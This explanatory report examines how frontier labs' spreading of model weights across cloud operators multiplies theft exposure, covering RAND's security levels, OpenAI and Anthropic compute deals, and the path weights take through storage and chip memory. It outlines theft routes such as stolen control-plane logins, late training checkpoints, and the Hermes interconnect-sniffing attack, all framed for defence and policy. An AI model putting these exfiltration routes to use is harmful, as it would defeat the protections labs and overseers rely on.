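# AI model weights on several cloud providers: how spreading compute multiplies exposure to theft

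## Model weights, compute operators and the five security levels

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. Training and running these models takes an enormous amount of computing hardware, and labs get much of it from cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. A model can only run on machines that hold a copy of it, so every provider that runs the model has a copy. Can a lab that keeps the same model with five providers still defend it against a capable state, meaning a government whose intelligence services can spend years and large budgets on stealing it?

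### What there is to steal

Thieves target the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them step by step as the model processes huge quantities of text and other data. The weights are then stored in files like any other data. To run the model, a program converts the user's words into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications to produce the answer. The program also needs the architecture, the order and shape of those calculations. RAND, a US research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

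The weights file therefore holds most of what a thief would want. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, on the estimate RAND used in 2024. Labs also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for customers who misuse them, but someone with the weights can undo that training and use the model without the lab watching. The same is true when anyone can download a model's weights. In that case, "those safeguards are gone", as Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

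In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. RAND counted the size as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than the theft of a design idea, which an engineer can memorize. The advantage is modest and applies mainly to closely watched networks, since two terabytes also fits on an ordinary external hard drive that a thief could carry in a coat pocket.

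A thief needs only one copy of a finished model's weights, because every copy works equally well. Stealing one leaves the rest in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. RAND concluded that even where a system's defences are otherwise comprehensive, one additional, less secure copy elsewhere is enough for the weights to be lost. A lab cannot recall stolen weights. By 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing news reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

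### Training and inference

Labs handle weights in two different ways. The first is training, which creates the weights and keeps changing them for weeks or months on a large cluster of tightly connected machines. Only the lab's own researchers and engineers, and whoever maintains the hardware, need access to that cluster.

Inference is running a model to answer requests, which for a commercial lab mostly means serving users. The weights no longer change, but the lab needs copies of them on enough machines to keep up with demand, and those machines must receive requests from the internet and send back answers. RAND distinguished five environments in which a lab must protect its weights: training, research on finished models, the lab's own internal use, public access through an application programming interface (API, the channel through which customers' software sends requests to a model),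 and deployment on the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently. The public API is the hardest to close off because it exists to answer requests from strangers.

### Who controls the machines

An operator is a company that runs the machines on which a lab trains or serves its models.

Suppose a lab rents a thousand machines from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI hardware. Each organisation has its own security perimeter, meaning the buildings, networks, systems and staff it controls and defends. CoreWeave's includes its buildings, guards, networks and technicians, and the lab's includes its offices, laptops and employees. When a lab engineer wants fifty more machines, she sends a request to CoreWeave's control plane, the administrative systems that create and configure machines, storage and keys and decide who can access them. The control plane checks her login,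 starts the machines, connects them to the storage that holds the lab's model weights and lets them use the key that decrypts the files. An attacker who steals a login with enough privileges can send the same kind of request and have the weights delivered to a machine he controls, without getting past a guard or finding a flaw in the lab's own code.

Labs place weights on machines under three main arrangements. They differ in who controls each layer.

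| Arrangement | Building | Machines | Control plane | Software that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity | Operator | Operator | Operator; the lab administers its own account | Lab |
| Cloud-run model service | Operator | Operator | Operator | Mostly the operator; the lab supplies the model |
| Lab-operated site | Lab, or its landlord | Lab | Lab | Lab |

When a lab rents capacity, it chooses the software, which gives it considerable control over how the weights load and who can read them. The operator still controls the hardware and its maintenance, including the firmware (the built-in code that starts a machine), the tools for restarting or wiping machines remotely, and the technicians who replace failed parts.

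The operator controls more in a cloud-run model service, where it sells the lab's model to its own customers on its own platform, as AWS does through Amazon Bedrock. The weights sit inside the operator's perimeter, and the operator's systems handle the customers' requests. How much the lab's engineers can see or change depends on the contract, so individual deals will depart from the general pattern in the table.

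A lab that runs its own site has no outside operator, but it still depends on other companies. If it leases the building, it may rely on a landlord for doors, power and cooling, and its chips still come from another company's factory. The lab also takes on work that large cloud companies have done for years. RAND lists cloud providers' data centers among the protections at the lowest level of its security scale, and notes that organisations gain a variety of protections by using modern cloud platforms. Moving weights to an outside operator can therefore make them more secure if the alternative is a badly run site of the lab's own. A lab with five operators, however, has to be satisfied with the security of all five.

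### The five security levels

RAND's scale is now the usual way to describe how well a lab protects its weights. It pairs five security levels (SL1 to SL5) with five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5).

- SL1 can likely stop OC1, the amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most attacks by OC2, professionals who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target, including capable hacker groups on a low-priority job.
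- SL3 can likely stop OC3, a mixed class of cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders (people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises).
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by OC4, the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount such operations more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most OC5 operations, the handful to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

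For the first four levels, RAND writes that a system "can likely" stop its attackers. For the fifth, it writes only that one could plausibly claim this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of detailed requirements for the fifth level, keeps the cautious phrasing and describes the attackers as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

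To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They placed each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods were likely feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that prepares only for criminals could leave all eight uncovered.

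The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, but less and less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a lab with several operators might bring five companies up to the required standard with ordinary diligence. But if the second group is right, a determined state will get the weights even from a single well-guarded site, and the number of operators changes only how much work that takes.

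In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In its view, off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But RAND's SL5 list also excluded any measure that needed novel research or was of unknown feasibility, so the obstacle was development work, some of which might take years. Inference was the main unresolved problem. RAND's SL5 design cuts the weights off from outside networks entirely, except for production use, and RAND called for more research on how to serve users at that level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) still listed it as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

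### Where the labs stand

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry whose aim, as of May 2025, was to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. In the same talk, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart said that no such information was public.

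About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on how labs protect the models they use internally, rated frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credited Anthropic with some controls closer to SL4, including a rule that machines may run only approved programs and a cap on outbound bandwidth. The network enforces that cap, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The essay's rating is at most about half a level above the earlier estimate. A difference that small may not reflect any real improvement, because different people made the two estimates using informal methods.

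None of these writers claims that a lab has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at frontier labs fall short of it. Nevo was harsher in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and concluded from the leading companies' public commitments that they had no current plan to secure their systems robustly.

Attackers have also improved since RAND drew up its classes. RAND warned that its scores described feasibility at the time and could change substantially. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a working exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. It also suggests that the latest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. Defences that would have stopped a criminal syndicate in 2024 may not stop one that uses such a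 model.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reports that in July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached internal systems, including the company's main code store. They were a much smaller group than the syndicates SL3 is meant to stop. OpenAI replied that this code store does not contain its model weights, so the break-in is evidence about the company's general security but only weak evidence about how close the researchers came to the weights. On 2 November 2026 the company announced an internal "security sprint" in which outside researchers will use OpenAI's own models to test its defences.

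Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote in his late 2026 essay *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from US companies. He worded this as a suspicion, and it should be treated as one.

Both estimates of current levels are for the labs, with no separate ratings for Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave, AWS or Google Cloud. But RAND defined its levels for systems, and a copy of the weights on an operator's machines is only as safe as the system that stores it. A lab could merit an SL3 rating for its own systems and still have a copy on an operator's system that does not meet SL2.

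## Why AI labs rent from several operators, and from whom

OpenAI rented from a single cloud operator for more than five years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, as PYMNTS recounts in *OpenAI Taps Google’s Cloud Service for Extra Computing Capacity*. By November 2026 OpenAI had signed capacity contracts with five more companies, and all three major US cloud platforms were offering its models. Anthropic now rents from about as many operators.

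### OpenAI after Azure

OpenAI got its first machines outside Microsoft's own data centers through Microsoft. In 2024, Oracle announced a partnership with Microsoft and OpenAI that extended Azure's AI platform onto Oracle's cloud, according to *OpenAI "bắt tay" Google* in the Vietnamese outlet Ngày Nay.

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in exchange for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it any new request for capacity before going elsewhere. OpenAI joined SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a program to build AI data centers, and in March it signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave worth nearly $12 billion. In May it signed with Google. Reuters reported the Google deal from unnamed sources, and OpenAI later confirmed that ChatGPT and its API would run on Google's infrastructure in the US, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, according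 to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. Unless the two companies had agreed on exceptions, Microsoft must have turned down the work that went to CoreWeave and Google.

Microsoft lost its right of first refusal after nine months. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced the change, along with a commitment to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with AWS for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, to be used for work ranging from running ChatGPT to training new models. All the capacity was due to be in place by the end of 2026. OpenAI has since committed to spending $100 billion on AWS over eight years, and its five-year deal with Oracle for Stargate is worth $300 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere*. The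 Oracle deal averages $60 billion a year, about 25 times the annual average of the March 2025 contract with CoreWeave.

The newest supplier, TensorWave, is a much smaller Las Vegas company that runs only AMD chips. It announced on 16 November 2026 that it would provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the machines will be at several US sites and serve only OpenAI. The first should start up in the first half of 2027. Neither company has named the sites.

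Throughout this period, only Azure could sell access to OpenAI's models through the API, even though AWS could run ChatGPT on its machines from November 2025. That exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms that let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. The products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. AWS announced the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models through Bedrock. In October, Google Cloud began a private preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for selected business customers, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026).

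### What Microsoft's licence covers

Microsoft differs from the other operators because it holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. A company that only rents out machines normally has no right to use the weights stored on them.

OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 gives the most detail. It defines "research" as the confidential methods used to develop models, including models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to research were to last until 2030, or until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that came sooner. Research excludes model architecture, model weights, the code for inference and fine-tuning, and anything related to data center hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to these as well, and its rights to models and products run through 2032.

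So the licence includes weights. The IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual property law, reads the announcement the same way. Lockwood, who summarised the deal on his own website, found the line between research and everything else unclear. This matters most for a model that OpenAI keeps to itself, since its weights could count as research or not. Microsoft would have rights to them either way, but for different lengths of time.

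The April 2026 amendment made the licence non-exclusive and kept the 2032 end date. The two companies did not mention weights this time, but they wrote that Microsoft would "continue" to have a licence for models and products, so the earlier terms on weights probably still apply. According to The Next Web, the amendment also removed the clause that tied Microsoft's commercial rights to AGI.

Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's weights does not necessarily mean it holds its own copy. Neither company has explained in these announcements whether OpenAI gives Microsoft a separate copy or Microsoft uses only the copies already running on Azure. A lab that ends an ordinary rental contract can delete its weights from the operator's machines and expect none to remain. But if OpenAI stopped renting from Azure, the licence would give Microsoft a legal basis for keeping the weights until 2032.

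### Anthropic's suppliers

The evidence on Anthropic's contracts is better because it published a prospectus for its planned sale of shares on 26 October 2026, and US law requires companies to disclose their large commitments in such a filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the deals named in the prospectus at a total of $782 billion to $807 billion.

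When Anthropic signed its latest agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". But Anthropic has promised Google more money over a shorter period, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times. Its minimum commitments average about $16 billion a year to Google and $11 billion to Amazon. Amazon's chips include Trainium, its own design for AI. Google provides its tensor processing units (TPUs), up to one million of them over the life of an earlier deal, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. Anthropic also gets TPUs through leases worth about $161 billion with Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them.

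The other contracts have grown quickly. In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic had committed $31.4 billion to Microsoft for Azure capacity, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, carried by CNA. A month later the figure was $44.9 billion. The deal with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, has also grown. SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 described payments of $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion in all, as the investor site InterCapital reports. The total was up to $84.5 billion in Anthropic's September draft and up to $120.5 billion in its October prospectus. Anthropic has also signed with Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia machines.

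Press reports also link Anthropic with CoreWeave and Fluidstack, a smaller AI cloud company. Neither appears in Tom's Hardware's list of the deals named in the prospectus, but that doesn't rule them out, because Anthropic also mentioned deals it did not describe. If those reports are right, at least eight companies rent capacity to Anthropic.

### The deals by arrangement

The table groups the contracts by the arrangements described earlier. The last group is the closest either lab has come to running its own sites, but another company still owns or manages the buildings in SB Energy's Ohio project and Anthropic's new data centers.

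| Arrangement | Lab | Operator or landlord | Size and term | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | A further $250 billion, announced October 2025 | Yes |
| | OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion over five years | None known |
| | OpenAI | CoreWeave | Nearly $12 billion over five years from March 2025 | None known |
| | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Signed May 2025; amount not announced | Yes |
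| | OpenAI | AWS | $38 billion (November 2025); later $100 billion over eight years | Yes |
| | OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts for six years, starting in 2027 | None known |
| | Anthropic | AWS | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| | Anthropic | Google | At least $114.5 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| | Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Yes |
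| | Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes |
| | Anthropic | Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | None known |
| | Anthropic | Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | None known |
| Cloud-run model service | OpenAI | Azure, AWS, Google Cloud | AWS from April 2026; Google preview from October 2026 | Yes, all three |
| | Anthropic | AWS, Google Cloud, Azure | 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 | Yes, all three |
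| Leased chips or sites | OpenAI | SB Energy (Ohio) | 20-year lease; first 800 megawatts in 2028 | None known |
| | Anthropic | Broadcom (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion in rent; five-year leases | None known |

Four of the operators develop their own models. Microsoft, the newest of them at the frontier, has released a family of in-house models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the change as "fully participating at the frontier", according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. AWS and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a large scale while competing with both labs.

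Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that the three can see its pricing and commercial terms. Neither article describes a warning about a rival reading the weights, although the same companies hold copies. Deliberate theft by a large cloud company seems unlikely because it would risk losing its other customers, though it would have more use for the weights than Lambda or CoreWeave would.

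### Why labs spread their compute

The best-documented reason for renting from several operators is a shortage of compute. Anthropic told investors that growth in AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and that its customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply. Companies preparing to sell shares have a reason to stress demand, but Anthropic has also paid more because of the shortage. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 this was not enough, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in April that OpenAI "would gladly take more capacity from us" in each of the next three years. Garman was selling that capacity, but OpenAI then kept signing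 other suppliers, which fits his comment.

When capacity is short, the delivery date can matter more than the operator, because a lab that insisted on one supplier would have to wait for that supplier's next data center. SpaceXAI's machines were due to reach full capacity in December 2026, and Microsoft's minimum payments began in November. AMD's first chips for Anthropic are due in 2027.

Labs also want several chip designs. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. When it announced more TPU capacity, it explained that this lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best. It has also ordered AMD chips, under a supply agreement that may exceed $20 billion. It has written software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its cloud providers, and told investors that this took years of investment. When Anthropic was starting to work with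 Trainium, its co-founder Tom Brown told Semafor that it was the only lab designing for more than one chip, because of the huge upfront cost, but that the benefits followed once it had paid.

Choosing a chip often means choosing an operator. Amazon developed its Trainium chips for its own cloud. OpenAI's contract with TensorWave grew out of its partnership with AMD, so OpenAI chose AMD chips before it chose who would run them. Google's chips, called TPUs, are less tied to its cloud than they were. Anthropic's Broadcom leases show that a lab can now get TPUs without renting all of them as a Google Cloud service. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that TPUs account for just over half of the value of the deals Anthropic has named, so a lab that uses several operators may still depend on one chip design.

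Price and bargaining power are harder to separate from the other motives, since no lab publishes what it would have paid with fewer suppliers. Anthropic says that moving work among chips and providers keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. OpenAI's history with Microsoft suggests that having other suppliers helps in negotiations. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft gave up exclusive hosting, then its right of first refusal, then exclusive sales rights, and OpenAI won a cap on the share of revenue it pays Microsoft. In return, Microsoft got the $250 billion Azure contract and an end to its own revenue payments to OpenAI, among other things. The Next Web traces the April terms to Amazon's decision in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

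The contracts limit that power once a lab has signed them. Anthropic said in the September draft of its prospectus that it could not cancel, or had to pay regardless of use, about 80 percent of its planned spending. If it uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it must pay the difference. It can threaten to place its next order elsewhere, but leaving altogether would cost it tens of billions of dollars. SpaceXAI is the exception, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

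That clause is also a reason to want other suppliers. If SpaceXAI cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to replace machines that cost it about $3.1 billion a month. An outage or a broken contract at one operator does less harm when the others keep running. Data Center Frontier lists resilience among the benefits of Anthropic's arrangement, which is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence that Anthropic signed the contracts for that reason. A lab with no spare machines cannot move one operator's work to another, and would probably have to slow its research or limit its customers' use until it found replacements.

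Suppliers also help labs pay for compute by investing in them. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have committed more if certain conditions are met. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of the deal to supply its chips. Critics call these deals circular, because a supplier's money can return to it as payment for machines. A lab that cannot yet pay for its compute out of revenue may prefer an operator that invests in it to a cheaper or more secure one that does not.

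Labs use the second arrangement, the cloud-run model service, mainly because customers want it. Large companies often commit to spend a fixed amount with their cloud provider, and they prefer to buy AI out of that budget. In its announcement of the Google deal, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026), OpenAI told customers they could use their Google Cloud commitments to pay for its models. Buying through their cloud provider also lets companies keep their existing security settings and access controls. The software company Superhuman went to Microsoft for that reason when only Azure sold OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web.

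Sales through the three large clouds grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026. The clouds take a fee, which Anthropic evidently considers worth paying to reach these customers. Its payments to sales partners, including the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion over the previous year.

A lab can sell a model through a cloud platform without putting the weights on the platform's machines, because the platform could pass each request to the lab. But Help Net Security reports that when developers' coding tools use OpenAI's models through Google's cloud, Google will process the requests, which suggests that the models run inside Google's perimeter. Google also sells its own competing Gemini models on Google Cloud.

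### Developers with their own data centers

Google has much less need to rent. It designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centers and has a cloud business large enough to sell capacity to two of its main rivals, so it can train and serve Gemini without sending the weights to another operator. This takes a lot of capital. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

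Google can also decide who waits when machines run short. A lab that rents from Google competes with Gemini for capacity, and Anthropic listed this among its risks. SpaceXAI also trains its own models and rents machines to Anthropic, on a smaller scale than Google.

A developer with enough data centers of its own may still want to sell its models through other companies' platforms. Microsoft has more machines than almost anyone, yet according to HotHardware its new in-house models will also appear on Fireworks AI, Baseten and OpenRouter, which offer models from many developers. To keep every copy of its weights on its own machines, a developer would have to avoid any platform that runs the models itself.

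OpenAI and Anthropic are moving some way toward Google's position. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, more than 20 times the power of the TensorWave deal. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate the campus. Anthropic has started a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers while Anthropic leases the compute. Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its spending and to make it less dependent on its competitors.

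Neither plan gives the lab a perimeter like Google's. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Leasing directly could improve security if it lets the lab watch the machines more closely than it could in a public cloud. But each new site adds another place where the lab's weights are held, unless the lab gives up an existing operator.

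### Could one operator supply a leading lab?

No single operator appears able to supply all of a leading lab's compute now on terms the lab would accept. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 lists commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute, equipment leases and data centers. Broadcom's leases are the largest share, at about 18 percent, and Google's share is about 14 percent. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, from Google and other providers. Even if Google supplied all of that capacity, its share would be only about a quarter of the combined total.

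These shares reflect choices as well as limits. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each run far more machines than one lab uses. Any of them could perhaps supply OpenAI or Anthropic alone, but it would have to turn away other customers and cut its own AI work. To use a single provider, OpenAI would also have to give up contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A single site might be enough for a lab later. The Ohio campus could eventually hold more computing power than some of today's contracts provide in total, but construction will run through 2032 and the first 800 megawatts will not arrive until 2028.

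Keeping a single model with one operator would be easier for a lab than keeping all of its compute there. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took most of the rest. Anthropic could in principle train and serve its newest model on one operator's machines, and use the other operators for research on older or smaller models. But it would have to fit all demand for the newest model into one operator's capacity, and customers who buy Claude through the other two large clouds would have to wait for that model or buy it elsewhere. The three large clouds together bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

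## How one trained model becomes thousands of copies

Even if a lab kept its newest model with one operator, there would be hundreds or thousands of copies of it. Each group of chips that answers users needs the weights in its own memory, and the operator needs stored copies to load those chips and reload them after a failure. Adding operators barely changes the number of running copies, but it means more companies hold the weights, and it adds stored files, transfers and versions for different chips.

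Labs publish little about how they store and move weights, but the general path can be inferred from how the hardware works and from common practice on large clusters.

### Training and checkpoints

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in Abilene, Texas, at the first Stargate campus. Oracle, which supplies the site, confirmed the location in November 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. OpenAI called the run its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics chips, mostly from Nvidia, that do the heavy calculations in AI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the type of machine in a quote published by PC Gamer. It holds 72 GPUs to a rack, so the run used about 1,400 racks. Training lasted an estimated 90 to 120 days, according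 to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). These sources don't establish whether every stage of training took place in Abilene.

Even this single site involves several companies. Crusoe developed the buildings on a campus that belongs to Lancium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*.

A cluster of this size holds many copies of the weights before training ends. Engineers usually split a large model across a group of chips and run many such groups in parallel on different data. After each step the groups exchange updates, so they all continue from the same weights. These copies are all in one place, and each step makes the previous version out of date.

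The weights stop changing once a model is being served, which gives a thief more time to steal them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a preprint on protecting weights in chip memory, points out that an attacker who can read only part of a machine's memory at a time could come back for the rest and fit the pieces together.

Chips fail often in a cluster of 100,000, so the cluster regularly saves the complete state of the run, called a checkpoint, and engineers restart from the latest one after a crash. A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because it includes more than the weights. Adam, a common training method, keeps two additional numbers for every weight to decide how far to adjust it. For a model with one trillion weights, three numbers of four bytes each per weight take up 12 terabytes, compared with two terabytes for the finished model.

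If a cluster saved a checkpoint of that size every hour for 90 to 120 days, it would produce 2,160 to 2,880 checkpoints, or 26 to 35 petabytes. A lab would probably delete most of them and keep the latest, plus a selection for testing. An early checkpoint is of little use to a thief, but one from the last weeks of training may be nearly as capable as the final model. A thief might even prefer a checkpoint saved before the lab trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, because there would be no refusals to remove.

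### From storage to the chips

Cloud operators normally encrypt files on disk and data crossing their networks. But ordinary AI chips cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights are readable on every machine that is using them. Encrypted storage also decrypts files for any account with the right permissions.

The table shows what happens to the weights at each step. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as a GPU or TPU, and host memory is the working memory of the server that contains the accelerators. The entries apply when the operator does not use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's owner during processing.

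| Step | Encrypted? | Who could read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No, in accelerator memory | Lab staff with access to the run; anyone who controls the machines |
| Checkpoints and master copy in storage | Normally yes | Any account that may read and decrypt the files |
| Transfer to another operator | Normally yes, on the network | The systems that send and receive the files, and their administrators |
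| Conversion for a type of chip | No, while the job runs | Whoever controls the job or the machine it runs on |
| Regional and local caches | Normally yes in regional storage; on servers' own disks it depends on the setup | The serving machines, and any account with the same permissions |
| Host memory | Usually no | Whoever has full control of the server |
| Accelerator memory | No | Whoever has full control of the server; possibly someone with physical access |
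| Backups | Normally yes | Accounts that can restore backups |
| Copies left after deletion | Yes, if the original file was | Anyone who finds one and still has the key |

When training ends, the lab saves the finished weights as a master copy and sends copies of it to each operator that will serve the model. Sending two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second, and the lab repeats the transfer whenever it updates the model. RAND argues that defenders can notice a transfer of terabytes, but this is harder on these routes because large transfers are routine, so security staff would have to tell a theft apart from an ordinary release.

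Thousands of machines would overload a single storage system if they all loaded the weights from it at once, so the operator usually keeps a cached copy close to the machines that need it in each region where it serves the model. It may keep more copies on fast disks inside the servers. When a server starts up, it reads the weights into host memory and passes them over an internal link to the accelerators, which hold them for as long as the service runs.

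Jain and colleagues describe Hermes, an earlier attack on this internal link. By recording the traffic, the attackers could rebuild a neural network exactly, without touching the chip or the software. The method requires equipment inside the server, so it suits a corrupt technician better than a remote hacker. Jain and colleagues also cite an attack in which a machine that took no part in serving the model copied accelerator memory through the link's idle capacity. That attack required control of the driver, the software through which a server operates its chips.

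Raw memory is also easier to interpret than it might seem, because common serving programs store the weights in long unbroken blocks and read them in the same order every time. The pattern shows where each layer of the model begins. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling this layout, which caused little loss of speed in their tests on openly available Llama and Qwen models. They present it as a way to make theft harder, and it does not stop someone who controls the server's operating system. Researchers who propose a defence have a reason to stress the danger, but the basic exposure does not depend on their tests, because an accelerator has to read the weights to run the model.

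### Where GPT-6 Astra runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that customers could get Astra through ChatGPT, OpenAI's own API, Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft began offering the model to a limited group of customers on 3 September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on its Azure blog (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026). Bedrock followed on 8 September. Within a week of Astra's release, OpenAI was selling a model trained on Oracle's campus through two other operators. Google Cloud began a private preview in October.

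The AWS documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 17 regions, from Oregon to São Paulo, where customers can call Astra. AWS doesn't necessarily keep a copy of the weights in each one. Oregon is the only region where it promises to process requests locally, and it may route requests from Frankfurt or Tokyo anywhere in the world. An operator can therefore sell a model in many countries while keeping its weights in few. AWS must have Astra's weights in Oregon and probably has them in at least one other American region.

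OpenAI gives a broader but vaguer picture in its list of the companies that process customer data for its API and business products. The copy from August 2026 names CoreWeave in five countries, Oracle in six, Google Cloud in six, AWS in the United States, and Cerebras, a chip company that also sells computing services, in the United States and Canada. Together these five companies cover 11 countries, and the list also includes Microsoft. The list predates Astra's release and is not broken down by model. Some of the listed sites may store or process customer data without holding the weights of a leading model.

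The campus where OpenAI trained Astra was running both training and inference in its first two buildings in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A single training site is therefore not necessarily isolated, because it may need outside connections to answer users' requests.

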